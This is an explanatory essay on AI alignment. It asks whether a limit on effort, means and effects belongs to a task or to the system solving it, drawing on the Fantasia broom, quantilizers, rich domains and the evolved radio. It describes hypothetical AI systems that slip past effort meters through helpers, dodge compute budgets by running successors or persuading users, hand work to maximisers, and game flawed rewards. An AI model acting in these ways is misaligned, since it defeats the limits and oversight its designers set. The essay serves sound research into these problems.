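# Whether boundedness belongs to a task or to the system solving it

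## What does it mean to call a task or a system bounded?

In artificial intelligence, a task or system is bounded if there is a limit on how much effort the system has reason to spend, on the options open to it, or on the changes it makes to the world. People usually apply the term to tasks. Winning a game of chess or filling a cauldron has a definite end, while making as much money as possible does not. It seems natural that a system given only tasks with a definite end will itself stay within limits. AI safety researchers care whether this is true because one proposal for using very capable systems safely is to give them only tasks of limited scope.

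Suppose an office manager types "Have the meeting room at 20 degrees at nine o'clock" into two systems. Both can read a thermometer and a clock, switch a heater, and send email. One is a stored table that lists "on" or "off" for every pair of temperature and time, and it never outputs anything else. The other is a general planner, trained on many kinds of work. It predicts the results of various sequences of switch settings and messages, then picks a sequence whose predicted results are good. The planner may just turn the heater on at eight. It may also write to the caretaker about the draughty windows, order a second thermometer in case the first one reads high, and ask the people next door to move their meeting so that nobody opens the connecting door. Both systems have the same instruction, room and equipment. If the task is bounded, its limit holds for the table but not for the planner,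 and we need to explain where that limit comes from.

### Tasks, solvers and policies

A *task* consists of an environment, a set of permitted actions, a success criterion and a time limit. The standard textbooks describe tasks in nearly the same way. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook on AI, list a performance measure, an environment, actuators (the parts through which a system acts) and sensors. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward), say that a choice of states, actions and rewards identifies a task. The time limit is less standard. Sutton and Barto allow for tasks that go on indefinitely, such as controlling an industrial process. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, argue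 that every realistic task should include a deadline and an energy budget, because a model that leaves out resources in effect assumes they are infinite.

A *solver* is any system that performs a task, by whatever method. Its *policy* is the rule, programmed or learned, that maps what it observes to what it does. Thórisson and colleagues deliberately leave the solver's controller out of their theory of tasks, to avoid confusing the learner with what is learned. They include its body, which they treat as two lists of variables, those the controller can read and those it can write to. The second list is close to the solver's *action interface*, the channels through which its outputs can affect the world.

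Where that interface lies is partly a choice. Sutton and Barto treat everything that a system cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, and they point out that one can describe driving in terms of pedals, tyre torques, muscle twitches or choices of where to go. The choice matters for any claim about limits, because "send an email" can be described as a single action or as whatever the email's reader can bring about.

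A *task description* is the written statement of a task, and it may leave out actions and effects that the real situation allows. The manager's sentence gives a success criterion and a time but doesn't mention windows, caretakers or neighbours. Some of these omissions are good practice. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to convey what they want, not how to get it. A chess program that earned points for capturing pieces might capture them even when doing so lost the game. Following this advice helps performance, and it leaves the solver to decide how to do the task.

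### Effort, means and effects

In *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defines a "Task", with a capital, as a goal inside an advanced AI, or a step towards one, that the AI can achieve as completely as it ever could with limited effort, in a limited time, and by optimising only a bounded region of space. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a Task, because it covers every paperclip anywhere and at any future time, and more effort always yields a preferable result. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the aim as a general system that can "paint all cars pink" without going on to fill its whole reachable future with pink cars.

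The definition places the goal inside the system, so it concerns the solver at least as much as the job. It also requires only that limited effort can achieve the goal, not that the solver will limit its effort. Arbital acknowledges that a solver that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success has no reason to look for a better one, but that this rule doesn't exclude needlessly laborious plans or enormous damage after the deadline. Having a Task as its goal also doesn't make the whole system bounded, because some subprocess might still be trying to improve memory efficiency as far as possible. A bounded system may also act on its own initiative. A commenter on the page objects that "task AI" suggests a system without autonomy, when the intended meaning is a possibly autonomous agent that settles for good enough.

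This definition combines three limits. A solver is *bounded in effort* if, past some point, it does not rate a plan higher for using more effort. It is *bounded in means* if the options it can find and take lie within a set that we can specify in advance. It is *bounded in effects* if the changes it causes stay within a stated region and period. A solver that lacks one of these limits is *open-ended* in that respect.

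Everyday examples show that each limit can fail while the others hold. A man who keeps checking that he has locked his front door only tries the handle and affects nothing beyond the doorstep, but every check makes him a little surer, so his effort has no natural end. A walker who gets rid of a cigarette by flicking it into dry grass does one thing and seeks nothing more, but starts a fire that burns a hillside. A neighbour getting a cat out of a tree stops when the cat is down and disturbs nothing outside the garden, but nobody could have listed in advance the ladder, tin of tuna and borrowed trampoline used in the rescue.

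Boundedness in effort is the easiest of these to misjudge, so a more exact statement is useful. Write $V(\pi)$ for the solver's own rating of a plan $\pi$ and $c(\pi)$ for the effort the plan takes. The solver is bounded in effort if there is some level $C$, short of the most it could exert, such that

$$\text{for every } \pi \text{ with } c(\pi) > C \text{ there is a } \pi' \text{ with } c(\pi') \le C \text{ and } V(\pi') \ge V(\pi).$$

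Every physical system eventually runs out of something, so everything would qualify without the clause about the most a system could exert. No such $C$ exists for the man at the door. The condition applies only to ratings, so it has the same gap as the 95% rule: a solver can meet it and still pick a laborious plan when an easy one would have done equally well.

The sphex wasp is an edge case. Russell and Norvig describe how it drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes inside to check before pulling it in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will do so dozens of times. A solver that works this way doesn't rate plans, so it counts as bounded in effort even though it may repeat the same steps all day. That seems right, because the repetition is wasteful but does not escalate into attempts to stop the entomologist.

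Some writers on AI alignment use the word differently. They call a task unbounded when a better plan can always achieve more, so that a capable system ends up attempting the hardest version it can manage. This sense depends on the score, while boundedness in effort depends on the solver's ratings. The two often agree, as with Russell and Norvig's imagined cleaning robot, whose score is the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. It does best by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, and the fixed hours and single floor don't prevent this. But the two senses can also disagree. Getting the meeting room to 20 degrees at nine is bounded in the alignment writers' sense, because the room is either at that temperature or it is not, yet a planner that ranks plans by their *probability* of success may go on finding slightly better ones all night. Conversely,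 a robot with a fixed rule to sweep once and stop is bounded in effort no matter how much the score rewards further sweeping.

### Functions and algorithms

Two solvers can do the same job very differently, and a distinction from computer science partly explains how. A *function* fixes which output follows which input, and an *algorithm* is a way of computing it. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky (2010) illustrates the distinction with sorting. Mergesort sorts the halves of a list and merges them, while quicksort picks an element, separates the smaller items from the larger ones and repeats on each group. Both produce the same output for every list. Yanofsky adds that no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function.

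A policy is a function in this sense, and a solver may compute it in very different ways. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which perceives the square it is on and whether that square is dirty. A table could store an action for every possible history of observations, which takes on the order of $4^T$ entries for $T$ steps. Three lines of code could produce the same behaviour by telling the cleaner to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other one. A table is infeasible for anything much larger, since one for chess would need at least $10^{150}$ entries and the observable universe has fewer than $10^{80}$ atoms.

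If two solvers compute the same function on every possible input and act through the same interface, they are equally bounded in means and effects, whatever happens inside them. The algorithm would then matter mainly for the resources it uses. But a task description rarely specifies the whole function. Russell and Norvig give their vacuum cleaner one point per clean square per time step, for 1,000 steps. Once both squares are clean, the three-line program moves back and forth until time runs out, but a cleaner that stayed put would earn the same points. Even in a world with two squares, a complete scoring rule doesn't determine whether the machine stops moving when the work is done.

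According to the article on levels of analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, specifying what a system achieves "typically underdetermines" how it does so. Its example is choosing the option with the highest expected value, meaning the average payoff weighted by probability. A system could calculate and compare the expected values, take the option that pays best in the most likely outcome, or sample a few possible outcomes and average them. These methods choose the same option in easy cases. But if one option usually pays slightly more and very occasionally ruins everything, a system that calculates expected values will avoid it, one that considers only the most likely outcome will take it, and one that samples will probably take it too. So the algorithm matters to boundedness because it determines what the solver does in untested cases that the description doesn't cover.

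Four kinds of solver cover most of the range from simple tables to general planners. A *lookup table* stores an answer for each input and computes nothing further. A *heuristic* is a fixed rule of thumb that gives an answer without comparing the consequences of alternatives, such as "brake when the car in front brakes". *Narrow search* compares alternatives drawn from a fixed, stated set, such as the legal moves in chess. A *general learned planner* is a trained system that predicts the consequences of many kinds of action, across many domains, and chooses among those actions.

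Training alone does not put a system in the last group. *Policy function approximations (PFAs)*, a guide to one class of decision rules, groups neural networks with lookup tables as functions that can map a situation directly to a decision without solving an optimisation problem. Planning adds flexibility. Russell and Norvig observe that one can redirect a goal-based taxi by naming a new destination, whereas a taxi that runs on fixed rules for when to turn needs new rules. This flexibility also makes a planner's options hard to list in advance, because the planner can find a route, or the option of emailing the caretaker, without anyone having written it down.

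### Three readings of "this task is bounded"

The sentence "this task is bounded" doesn't specify a solver. On the *some-solver reading*, at least one solver stays bounded while performing the task. On the *every-solver reading*, all solvers in a stated class stay bounded while performing it. On the *trained-solver reading*, the solver that training will produce stays bounded while performing it. Each reading also requires a sense of "bounded", because a claim may be true about means but false about effort.

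In the office example, the some-solver reading is true for means because the table heats the room with two possible outputs. The planner heats the same room through the same channels, but its options include whatever a caretaker, a supplier or a neighbour might do on request. The every-solver reading is therefore false for the class of all solvers with access to the heater and the email account.

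Neither fact settles the trained-solver reading. Suppose the office trains a system over a thousand mornings and scores it only on the temperature at nine. If the table and the planner would both have hit 20 degrees every time, they earn the same score, so the score can't be used to tell whether training will produce one of them or something in between. The trained solver is bounded if training produces something like the table, and open-ended if it produces the planner. Either way, a bounded solver exists and not every solver is bounded. Someone who hears the manager's sentence and pictures a thermostat has therefore confirmed only the some-solver reading.

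If every solver in a class is bounded, then so is the trained one, provided it belongs to the class. If the trained one is bounded and does the job, then some solver is. Neither implication holds in reverse, so the three readings need different evidence. A single working thermostat proves the some-solver reading. The trained-solver reading requires knowledge of the training process or its product. The every-solver reading requires an argument that doesn't depend on the solver's internals, and sometimes a change of wiring provides one. If the email account is disconnected and the heater switch is the only output, every possible solver can only choose "on" or "off" at any moment, so it is bounded in means. It need not be bounded in effort, since a planner could still spend the whole night working out the best minute to flip the switch.

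## Can one goal be bounded for one decision rule and open-ended for another?

It can, at least where effort is concerned. The usual illustration comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it carries water until the workshop floods. On Arbital, Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that a goal can look limited in space, time and difficulty and still give one kind of solver a reason to keep working. Whether it does depends on the solver's *decision rule*, the step that turns its ratings of plans into a choice.

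### The cauldron argument

Suppose Mickey wants the cauldron full by 1 pm. Yudkowsky gives the broom a *utility function*, a numerical score for outcomes:

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is at least 90\% full by 1 pm} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The broom's goal covers one cauldron on one morning. A full cauldron earns the highest possible score, 1, and a modest amount of carrying seems enough to fill it. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* is the transcript of a talk by Nate Soares, who directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment organisation. It adds that the broom earns no points per bucket; such points would have given it an obvious incentive to overfill the cauldron.

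Now suppose the broom maximises *expected* utility, the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities. With scores of 1 and 0, the expected utility of a plan is just the probability that the cauldron ends up full. That probability never reaches 1, because the broom's camera may be faulty or a memory error may have corrupted its record of what it poured. Yudkowsky appeals to Cromwell's rule, a statistical principle that only matters of logic should be given probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If some doubt always remains and another bucket always removes a little of it, then adding another bucket always raises expected utility.

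To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the broom is 99% confident that the cauldron is full, and each extra bucket halves the remaining doubt. The last column subtracts a penalty of 0.001 for each extra bucket.

| Extra buckets | Probability that the cauldron is full | Gain from the latest bucket | Probability minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.994 |
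| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.9955 |
| 3 | 0.99875 | 0.00125 | 0.99575 |
| 4 | 0.999375 | 0.000625 | 0.995375 |

Four systems can have the same cauldron, deadline and success criterion and still not all add the same number of buckets. A pure maximiser keeps adding buckets because each one raises the probability of success. A maximiser with a penalty for each bucket stops after three, because the penalty for a fourth would exceed the gain. A *satisficer* accepts any plan that reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.95, the probability is already above it, so the satisficer adds no buckets, provided it takes the first acceptable plan it finds. A lookup table with the row "full: stop" also adds none, because it doesn't try to raise a probability.

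Under the earlier definition of boundedness in effort, the pure maximiser's rating $V$ is the probability in the second column. It keeps rising with effort, so there is no level of effort beyond which the ratings stop improving. The 1 pm deadline limits the time available but doesn't change this, because a broom with an hour left can still work faster or get other brooms to help.

Halving is only a convenient assumption, since the argument requires only that some doubt remains and that some further effort would reduce it. If the cauldron were so full that more water made no difference, the broom could look for leaks or measure the level again. Rounding might stop the broom by accident. A program that stored its confidence in the usual 64-bit format would round it to exactly 1 within fifty buckets. But a program that stored the doubt instead could go on halving it for more than a thousand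 buckets, so rounding is not a reliable way to stop the broom.

If a maximising broom's utility function included the cauldrons it might have to fill tomorrow, water and time would have other uses, and the broom would stop when those uses were worth more than a slightly higher chance that today's cauldron was full. That changes the broom's goal. Some critics argue that a really intelligent broom would be less single-minded and would think about tomorrow's cauldrons, but intelligence alone makes the broom better at finding plans that score well on the goal it has.

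*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions and an agent that picks whichever sequence of actions leads to the final state it values most. Some actions return at least as many resources as they use, such as building solar panels that generate as much energy as it took to make them. Taking such an action in a region the agent doesn't care about never lowers its score, and raises it whenever the best plan for another region needs the extra resources. The model has no uncertainty, so an agent that cared only about a cauldron that was already full would be indifferent to having more resources. An agent with the broom's uncertainty would always have a use for them.

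### Charging for effort

The obvious repair is to make effort cost something. If $p(\pi)$ is the probability of success under plan $\pi$, $c(\pi)$ the effort it takes and $\lambda$ the charge per unit, the solver maximises

$$V(\pi) = p(\pi) - \lambda\, c(\pi).$$

This bounds effort however the uncertainty is distributed. Doing nothing scores at least 0, and because $p$ can't exceed 1, any plan that takes more than $1/\lambda$ units of effort scores below 0. With a penalty of 0.001 per bucket, no plan that uses more than 1,000 buckets is worth choosing.

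*Embedded* agents are part of the world they act on, so thinking uses up resources just as physical work does. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* considers an agent whose goal includes economical use of computing power. Searching for a better plan uses some of that power, so the agent has to weigh the benefit of more search against the power it would use. It can fully maximise expected utility while searching only moderately hard.

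Someone has to set the charge, and in the example a fairly wide range of values works. If filling the empty cauldron takes 40 buckets, a charge above about 0.025 makes it best to leave the cauldron empty. A charge of 0.00001, a hundred times smaller than the one in the table, leads to nine extra buckets instead of three. The choice of charge matters more when doubt shrinks more slowly than it does in this example.

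The larger weakness is that a charge covers only the effort that somebody counts. Suppose the meter counts the buckets the broom carries itself, and enlisting a second broom registers as one bucket. If the helper then carries ten, the doubt falls to about 0.00001 and the plan scores roughly 0.999. That beats the 0.99575 the broom gets by carrying three buckets itself, and every further bucket the helper carries raises the score. The charged maximiser has become open-ended because the meter doesn't count the helper's buckets. The designer could count them too, but would then have to decide whether to count the work of the helper's own helpers, a diverted stream, or help from the neighbours.

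A maximiser charged for effort will tend to find gaps like this, because it still chooses the highest-scoring plan, and plans that avoid the meter score well. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider a safety measure unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system failing to think of some particular strategy. An effort charge meets that standard only if the meter covers all the effort a plan causes. That may be feasible inside a single computer, which can count its processor cycles, but it is much harder once the plan involves other machines or people.

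### Accepting what is good enough

People often say "satisficing" without specifying whether they mean the goal or the rule for choosing. The broom's utility function is already satisficing in one sense, because an outcome is either satisfactory or not. Arbital's *Mild optimization* shows that such a goal does little to limit a maximiser. If the goal is to paint at least one car pink, a maximiser still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. If spending one more erg of energy (a very small unit) always leads to a preferable prospect, the maximiser has a reason to use up all the energy in the universe.

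A satisficing *rule*, such as the 95% rule above, puts the threshold on expected utility instead. It rates every plan 1 or 0, so the satisficer's effort is bounded as long as some ordinary plan passes. In the example, a threshold of 0.9999 would require seven extra buckets, and a threshold of 1 would keep the broom working forever.

The satisficer may still flood the workshop, because its rule leaves open which acceptable plan it takes. This is an improvement on the maximiser, which prefers flooding. Whether the satisficer floods the workshop depends on how it searches for and selects a plan, which the rule "accept anything above 0.95" doesn't specify. A satisficer that tries plans in order of simplicity will probably stop early. One that calls a standard planning routine and takes the top-ranked result will behave exactly like a maximiser while still obeying its rule. As Arbital points out,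 taking the best option is often just as easy to program as taking a random good one.

The effort can also return through delegation. For a satisficer that can modify itself or build other systems, switching on a maximiser may be an easy way to pass the threshold. In Yudkowsky's terms, the satisficer is *reflectively consistent*, because it approves of its own way of choosing, but not *reflectively stable*, because it approves of other ways too. Delegation does not require a second AI. A thermostat also forces part of the world towards a target, and it is hard to draw a line between a useful device and a new optimiser.

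Telling the satisficer to take the acceptable plan that needs the least effort rules out the flood if flooding is laborious. But the solver then minimises whatever effort is counted, which makes the helper broom attractive again.

### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on *quantilizers* replaces the threshold with a controlled amount of randomness. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces her work, describes the method. A quantilizer starts with a distribution over actions that is reasonably safe to draw from, such as the actions people would take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then draws at random from the best fraction $q$. With $q = 1$, it imitates the people, and as $q$ shrinks towards 0 it approaches a maximiser over the actions in the distribution.

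Suppose 1,000 apprentices have each filled a cauldron. Once it looked full, 600 stopped, 300 added one more bucket, 99 added two, and one kept pouring until the room flooded. If we rank them by how confident we can be that the cauldron is full, the one who flooded the room comes first, followed by the 99 who added two buckets. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ copies one of these hundred at random, so it adds two buckets 99% of the time and floods the room 1% of the time, ten times as often as the apprentices did.

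Tenfold is also the most it can go up, and the proof is short. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. An action wholly inside the best fraction has its probability scaled up by $1/q$, so that the probabilities still add to 1. An action below the cut-off gets 0. An action that straddles the cut-off counts only in part and gets less than the full scaling. In every case, then,

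$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Let $h(a) \ge 0$ be any cost of an action, including one that the utility function leaves out. Multiplying both sides by $h(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,h(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the expected cost of drawing from the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows what the cost is. If $h$ counts extra buckets, the bound also limits expected effort, although the quantilizer still ranks filling more buckets higher. The random draw limits the effort because it can't concentrate on the top of the ranking.

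A factor of ten is reassuring only if the expected damage it multiplies is small. Suppose a flood does damage worth ten full cauldrons. The apprentices' expected damage is then 0.01, and the quantilizer's is 0.1 at $q = 0.1$. At $q = 0.01$ the quantilizer's expected damage is 1, which cancels the value of filling the cauldron, and at $q = 0.001$ it floods the room every time. The measured score still rises each time $q$ is lowered. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes $q$ as a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes conditioning a generative model (one that has learned to produce examples like those in its training data) on a good result and sampling from it. The question then becomes whether the model's samples resemble what people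 would really do.

The bound also assumes that $h$ is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens without it. He splits true performance into the stated reward and a hidden part that the designer cares about but didn't write down. If the hidden part can only subtract, or can add only a limited amount, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee of any strategy. If the hidden part can add without limit but subtract only a limited amount, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than the quantilizer. If it can add or subtract without limit, imitation still has a guarantee but the quantilizer doesn't.

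Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the pure reward-maximiser leaned and fell over. Maximisers also exploited the reward in the other two tasks, a car in a valley and a pinball game, and the quantilizers beat them on true performance in all three. Compared with imitation, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the car and pinball tasks. The theory provided a guarantee only for pinball. The quantilizers were approximate and trained on between 380 and 3,835 recorded attempts, so the results are better evidence about whether the method is practical than about the bound.

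*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that sometimes observes false rewards. The agent can stay in any state it chooses, and it picks at random among the states with high observed reward. Under some further simplifying assumptions, if at most 0.1% of states have corrupted readings, the agent loses on average no more than about 0.06 per step out of a possible reward of 1. A maximiser could settle permanently on a corrupted state. The random choice is safe because many states have high observed reward and few are corrupted, which a designer would have to know beforehand.

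Repetition weakens the guarantee. If the broom draws one plan for the whole morning, any given plan is at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was among the apprentices. If it draws separately for each of six buckets with $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence of six choices can become $10^6$ times as likely. The total damage is still at most ten times the apprentices' total if the damage from each bucket simply adds up, but that bound can fail when the damage comes from the combination, such as when any one bucket is harmless but six in a row burst the drain. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly, along with settings where everyday actions have very large good or bad effects.

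Writers disagree about whether a quantilizer would hand its work to a maximiser. MIRI argues that it can avoid doing so if delegation would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. The bound helps to reconcile these views. If one apprentice in a million would build a maximiser, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does so with probability at most one in 100,000. This protection depends on apprentices rarely building maximisers, so it might be very weak in a distribution based on software engineers, who write optimising programs all the time.

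### Every subprocess has to stop too

Fixing the top-level rule is not enough if the system's subroutines are still open-ended. In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Soares says that the optimisation subroutines of a "Task AGI" (a general system built for limited goals) must also be Tasks in Yudkowsky's sense. If the memory-saving subprocess mentioned earlier can always save another byte by working harder, and can use the broom's abilities to do so, it may keep the system busy long after the cauldron is full.

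The condition sounds stricter than it needs to be. Many routines in ordinary software find the exact best answer. A navigation program may compute the shortest route to the last metre and then halt, because the map is finite and the procedure has a fixed number of steps. It doesn't evaluate plans for getting a larger map or a faster processor. A subprocess threatens boundedness when it both prefers ever better results and can choose how much effort to spend on them. Yudkowsky makes a similar exception for fixed, known algorithms that run locally, although he wants them to satisfice and wouldn't allow them to build anything more complicated than a pocket calculator.

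MIRI warns that the safety of the top-level objective may not matter if the builders can't tell whether a subprocess is acting as a resourceful, open-ended optimiser. An engineer can check each subprocess in a hand-written program, but this is much harder in a trained network, whose internal routines nobody wrote down. Bounded subprocesses also don't guarantee a bounded system. Each trip the maximising broom makes to the well is a small job with a clear end, but the rule for starting another trip has no stopping point.

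### Budgets and completion tests

One could reply that all this comes from careless instructions, and that a budget and a clear test of completion would make the task bounded again no matter who performed it. *The advantage of not being open-ended*, an online essay, argues along these lines, starting with a woodcutter who has ten trees to fell and a blunt axe. He should sharpen the axe until another minute of sharpening saves only six seconds per tree. There is a definite best point to stop because he has only ten trees, whereas with an unlimited supply he might never stop sharpening.

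The essay applies this to a program that can improve both chess programs and itself. The program gets 10,000 processor cycles to write a proposal. Once a person approves it, the program gets 10,000,000 cycles to divide between improving itself and improving the chess program. The essay recommends setting tasks the way people set chess puzzles, with a test that always shows whether an answer is good enough.

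The woodcutter example works, but largely because of his decision rule. He is a maximiser who wants to finish ten trees in the least time, so every minute of sharpening counts against him. If he wanted instead to be as certain as possible that ten trees were down, the task would still be ten trees, but the time spent checking them would no longer give him a reason to stop.

If hardware cuts the power after 10,000,000 cycles, the computation ends whatever the program prefers. But the program may still rate every plan that uses more cycles above every plan that uses fewer. A commenter on the essay therefore objects that the program will search for ways round the limit, perhaps by running a successor on another computer or talking its users into an extension, while its users merely hope that the search fails. In the commenter's view, the goal itself should need only limited resources. Open-ended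 goals are easy to write by accident. The essay advises against asking a program simply to maximise something, yet its own sample instruction tells the program to divide its budget "with the aim of maximising" the chess program's expected ability.

The effect of a completion test also depends on where the test sits. Suppose a float switch in the cauldron cuts off the broom's power when the water reaches the mark. The stop then happens outside the broom's ratings, much like the table's row "full: stop", and the broom's remaining doubts can't affect it unless the broom can tamper with the switch. If Mickey instead tells a maximising broom to make the switch read "full", the broom can be uncertain about that too. It may have misread the switch, or the switch may stick, and one more bucket could help. Chess puzzles feel safer partly because a short program can check a checkmate exactly, which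 leaves much less room for doubt than a camera pointed at a cauldron. A maximiser could still keep checking whether the program was right, though.

Budgets and tests therefore limit effort when something the solver can't influence enforces them, or when the solver's own decision rule is to stop once it passes the test. If they are only added to the wording of a goal, a maximiser is still uncertain whether it has met the goal, though the condition is more precise. Limiting effort also doesn't limit the means a solver uses or the effects it has. If there is a sluice gate above the workshop, opening it takes less work than carrying forty buckets, so a broom penalised for each bucket it carries has a reason to open the gate.

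## What happens when the real situation offers more options than the task description names?

A broom that opens the sluice gate uses something Mickey never mentioned and may not have known about. Task descriptions usually name a few objects and actions, but the real situation offers many more. Some solvers can't use any of these extras, but for one that can, the task is less limited than its description suggests.

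### Logical chess and real chess

Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, distinguishes two games that people call chess. In *logical* chess, the universe consists only of a board and two players, and the rules of chess are its laws of physics, so the players can only make legal moves. In real-world chess, the board is in a room, and a player could also bribe the opponent, drug them, or rearrange the pieces while they aren't looking.

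The rules of chess forbid all this, but they don't make it impossible. A bishop can't move like a rook in logical chess, just as nothing in our universe can outrun light, but in real chess a player can push the bishop anywhere. The rule constrains the player only if they choose to follow it or somebody else enforces it. A task can therefore permit far fewer actions than the solver's interface allows.

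Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists a dozen options open to a player in a real game. They include bribing the opponent with candy, bribing the referees, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. The last is to find another way to get whatever winning was supposed to bring. For example, a player who only wants the prize money might find it easier to steal it.

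One of the extra options, playing the move most likely to fool this particular opponent, is harder to exclude because it can be legal. A program that outputs only legal moves can't offer anyone candy, but if it knows the opponent's habits, it can still choose moves for their effect on the opponent's nerves or memory. Restricting a player to legal moves removes most of the extra options but doesn't quite turn real chess into logical chess, because the moves can still affect the person looking at the board.

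### Rich and narrow domains

A solver's *domain* is the setting in which it acts. A domain is *rich* relative to a given intelligence if it meets two conditions. First, it contains too many strategies, too irregularly arranged, for that intelligence to search through and find all the best ones. Second, its known workings don't allow firm limits on what could happen there or what a player could achieve. A domain that isn't rich is *narrow*.

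Logical tic-tac-toe is narrow. Its nine squares can be filled in at most $9! = 362{,}880$ orders, and a person can learn to play it perfectly. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies, so extra intelligence gives no advantage. Logical chess is far too large for anyone to search completely, but we can still set firm limits on what can happen in it. For example, no sequence of moves can put a thirty-third piece on the board. Yudkowsky counts logical chess as not rich, and the second condition explains why.

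He also thinks that only an imaginary domain can be indisputably narrow, because everything in the real universe interacts. A pebble thrown on Earth, for example, pulls very slightly on the Moon. Arbital concedes that an AI probably couldn't use this pull, because it couldn't isolate an effect on the Moon that it could control. An interaction is an option only for a solver that can find and control it, so a domain's richness depends partly on the solver.

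The same page applies this to *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. One approach to building them safely is to restrict an oracle's options so drastically that the domain becomes narrow from the oracle's own perspective. The designers also need to know this with enough confidence to go ahead. Extra options in the real situation are harmless in this respect if the system can't reach any of them, but its designers may misjudge what it can reach.

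A system remains bounded in means if it can't represent the extra options its situation offers. Suppose a lookup table plays a chess endgame on a real board by sending moves to a robot arm. The opponent might be short of money, the referee might be corrupt, and there might be a suitcase of cash beside the board. A person could think of many ways to exploit this, but the table has no entries for them and would play the same move regardless. A narrow search that compares legal moves using the rules of chess is limited in the same way, whereas a general planner with a voice and some knowledge of people might include bribery among its options.

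The room can still influence a table through the way the table was made. Suppose someone fills in the table by trying moves against one human opponent and keeping whatever wins. If that opponent panics whenever a pawn gets close to promotion, the table may end up full of early pawn pushes, although nothing in it represents panic. Its outputs are still legal moves, but some of them work for reasons unrelated to chess.

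Surprises like this don't require a clever system. Superior skill can make a system unpredictable, since anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well. But Arbital notes that a system less competent than a person may also be unpredictable if it searches a part of the domain that people handle badly, and suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. With a more capable system, we may also fail to recognise a solution when we see it. Someone from the eleventh century could understand cooling a house with river water, but wouldn't recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to do it. We can't easily list a solver's options in advance if we wouldn't recognise some of them even after seeing them.

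### A search for an oscillator that found a radio

A search can consider only a fixed, stated set of alternatives and still not have bounded means, as an electronics experiment shows. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a regular frequency. The experiment used an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a population of candidate designs and builds the next generation from the better ones. The circuit board held ten transistors connected through a grid of programmable switches. Each candidate was a pattern of switch settings, and the computer scored it by setting the switches on the physical board and measuring the circuit's output.

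The target was 25 kHz, without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. The score was

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60 \text{ Hz} \\[2mm] a & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the average strength of the output, $f$ its average frequency and $k$ a constant. The term in brackets is largest when the frequency is on target. The ratio of the lowest measured frequency to the highest rewards a steady output. The separate reward for strength was a practical compromise. Transistor networks hardly ever oscillate by chance, and preliminary experiments had confirmed this, so Layzell gave credit for any strong output, even noise, to get the process started.

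Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, and seem to have done so by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Each measurement consisted of 20 samples taken over about 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to get a good score. The test checked whether a suitable signal appeared at the output, so a circuit could pass by picking up a signal instead of generating one.

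Anyone could have listed the switch settings in this search beforehand, but nobody would have listed "receive a signal from the computer on the next desk" as an option. Whether the search was bounded in means therefore depends on how we describe its options, much as "send an email" can mean one action or everything the recipient might do. Even with a complete list of switch settings, nobody could tell from the list what each setting would do in that room. When the researchers simulated a working oscillator with all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulation didn't oscillate.

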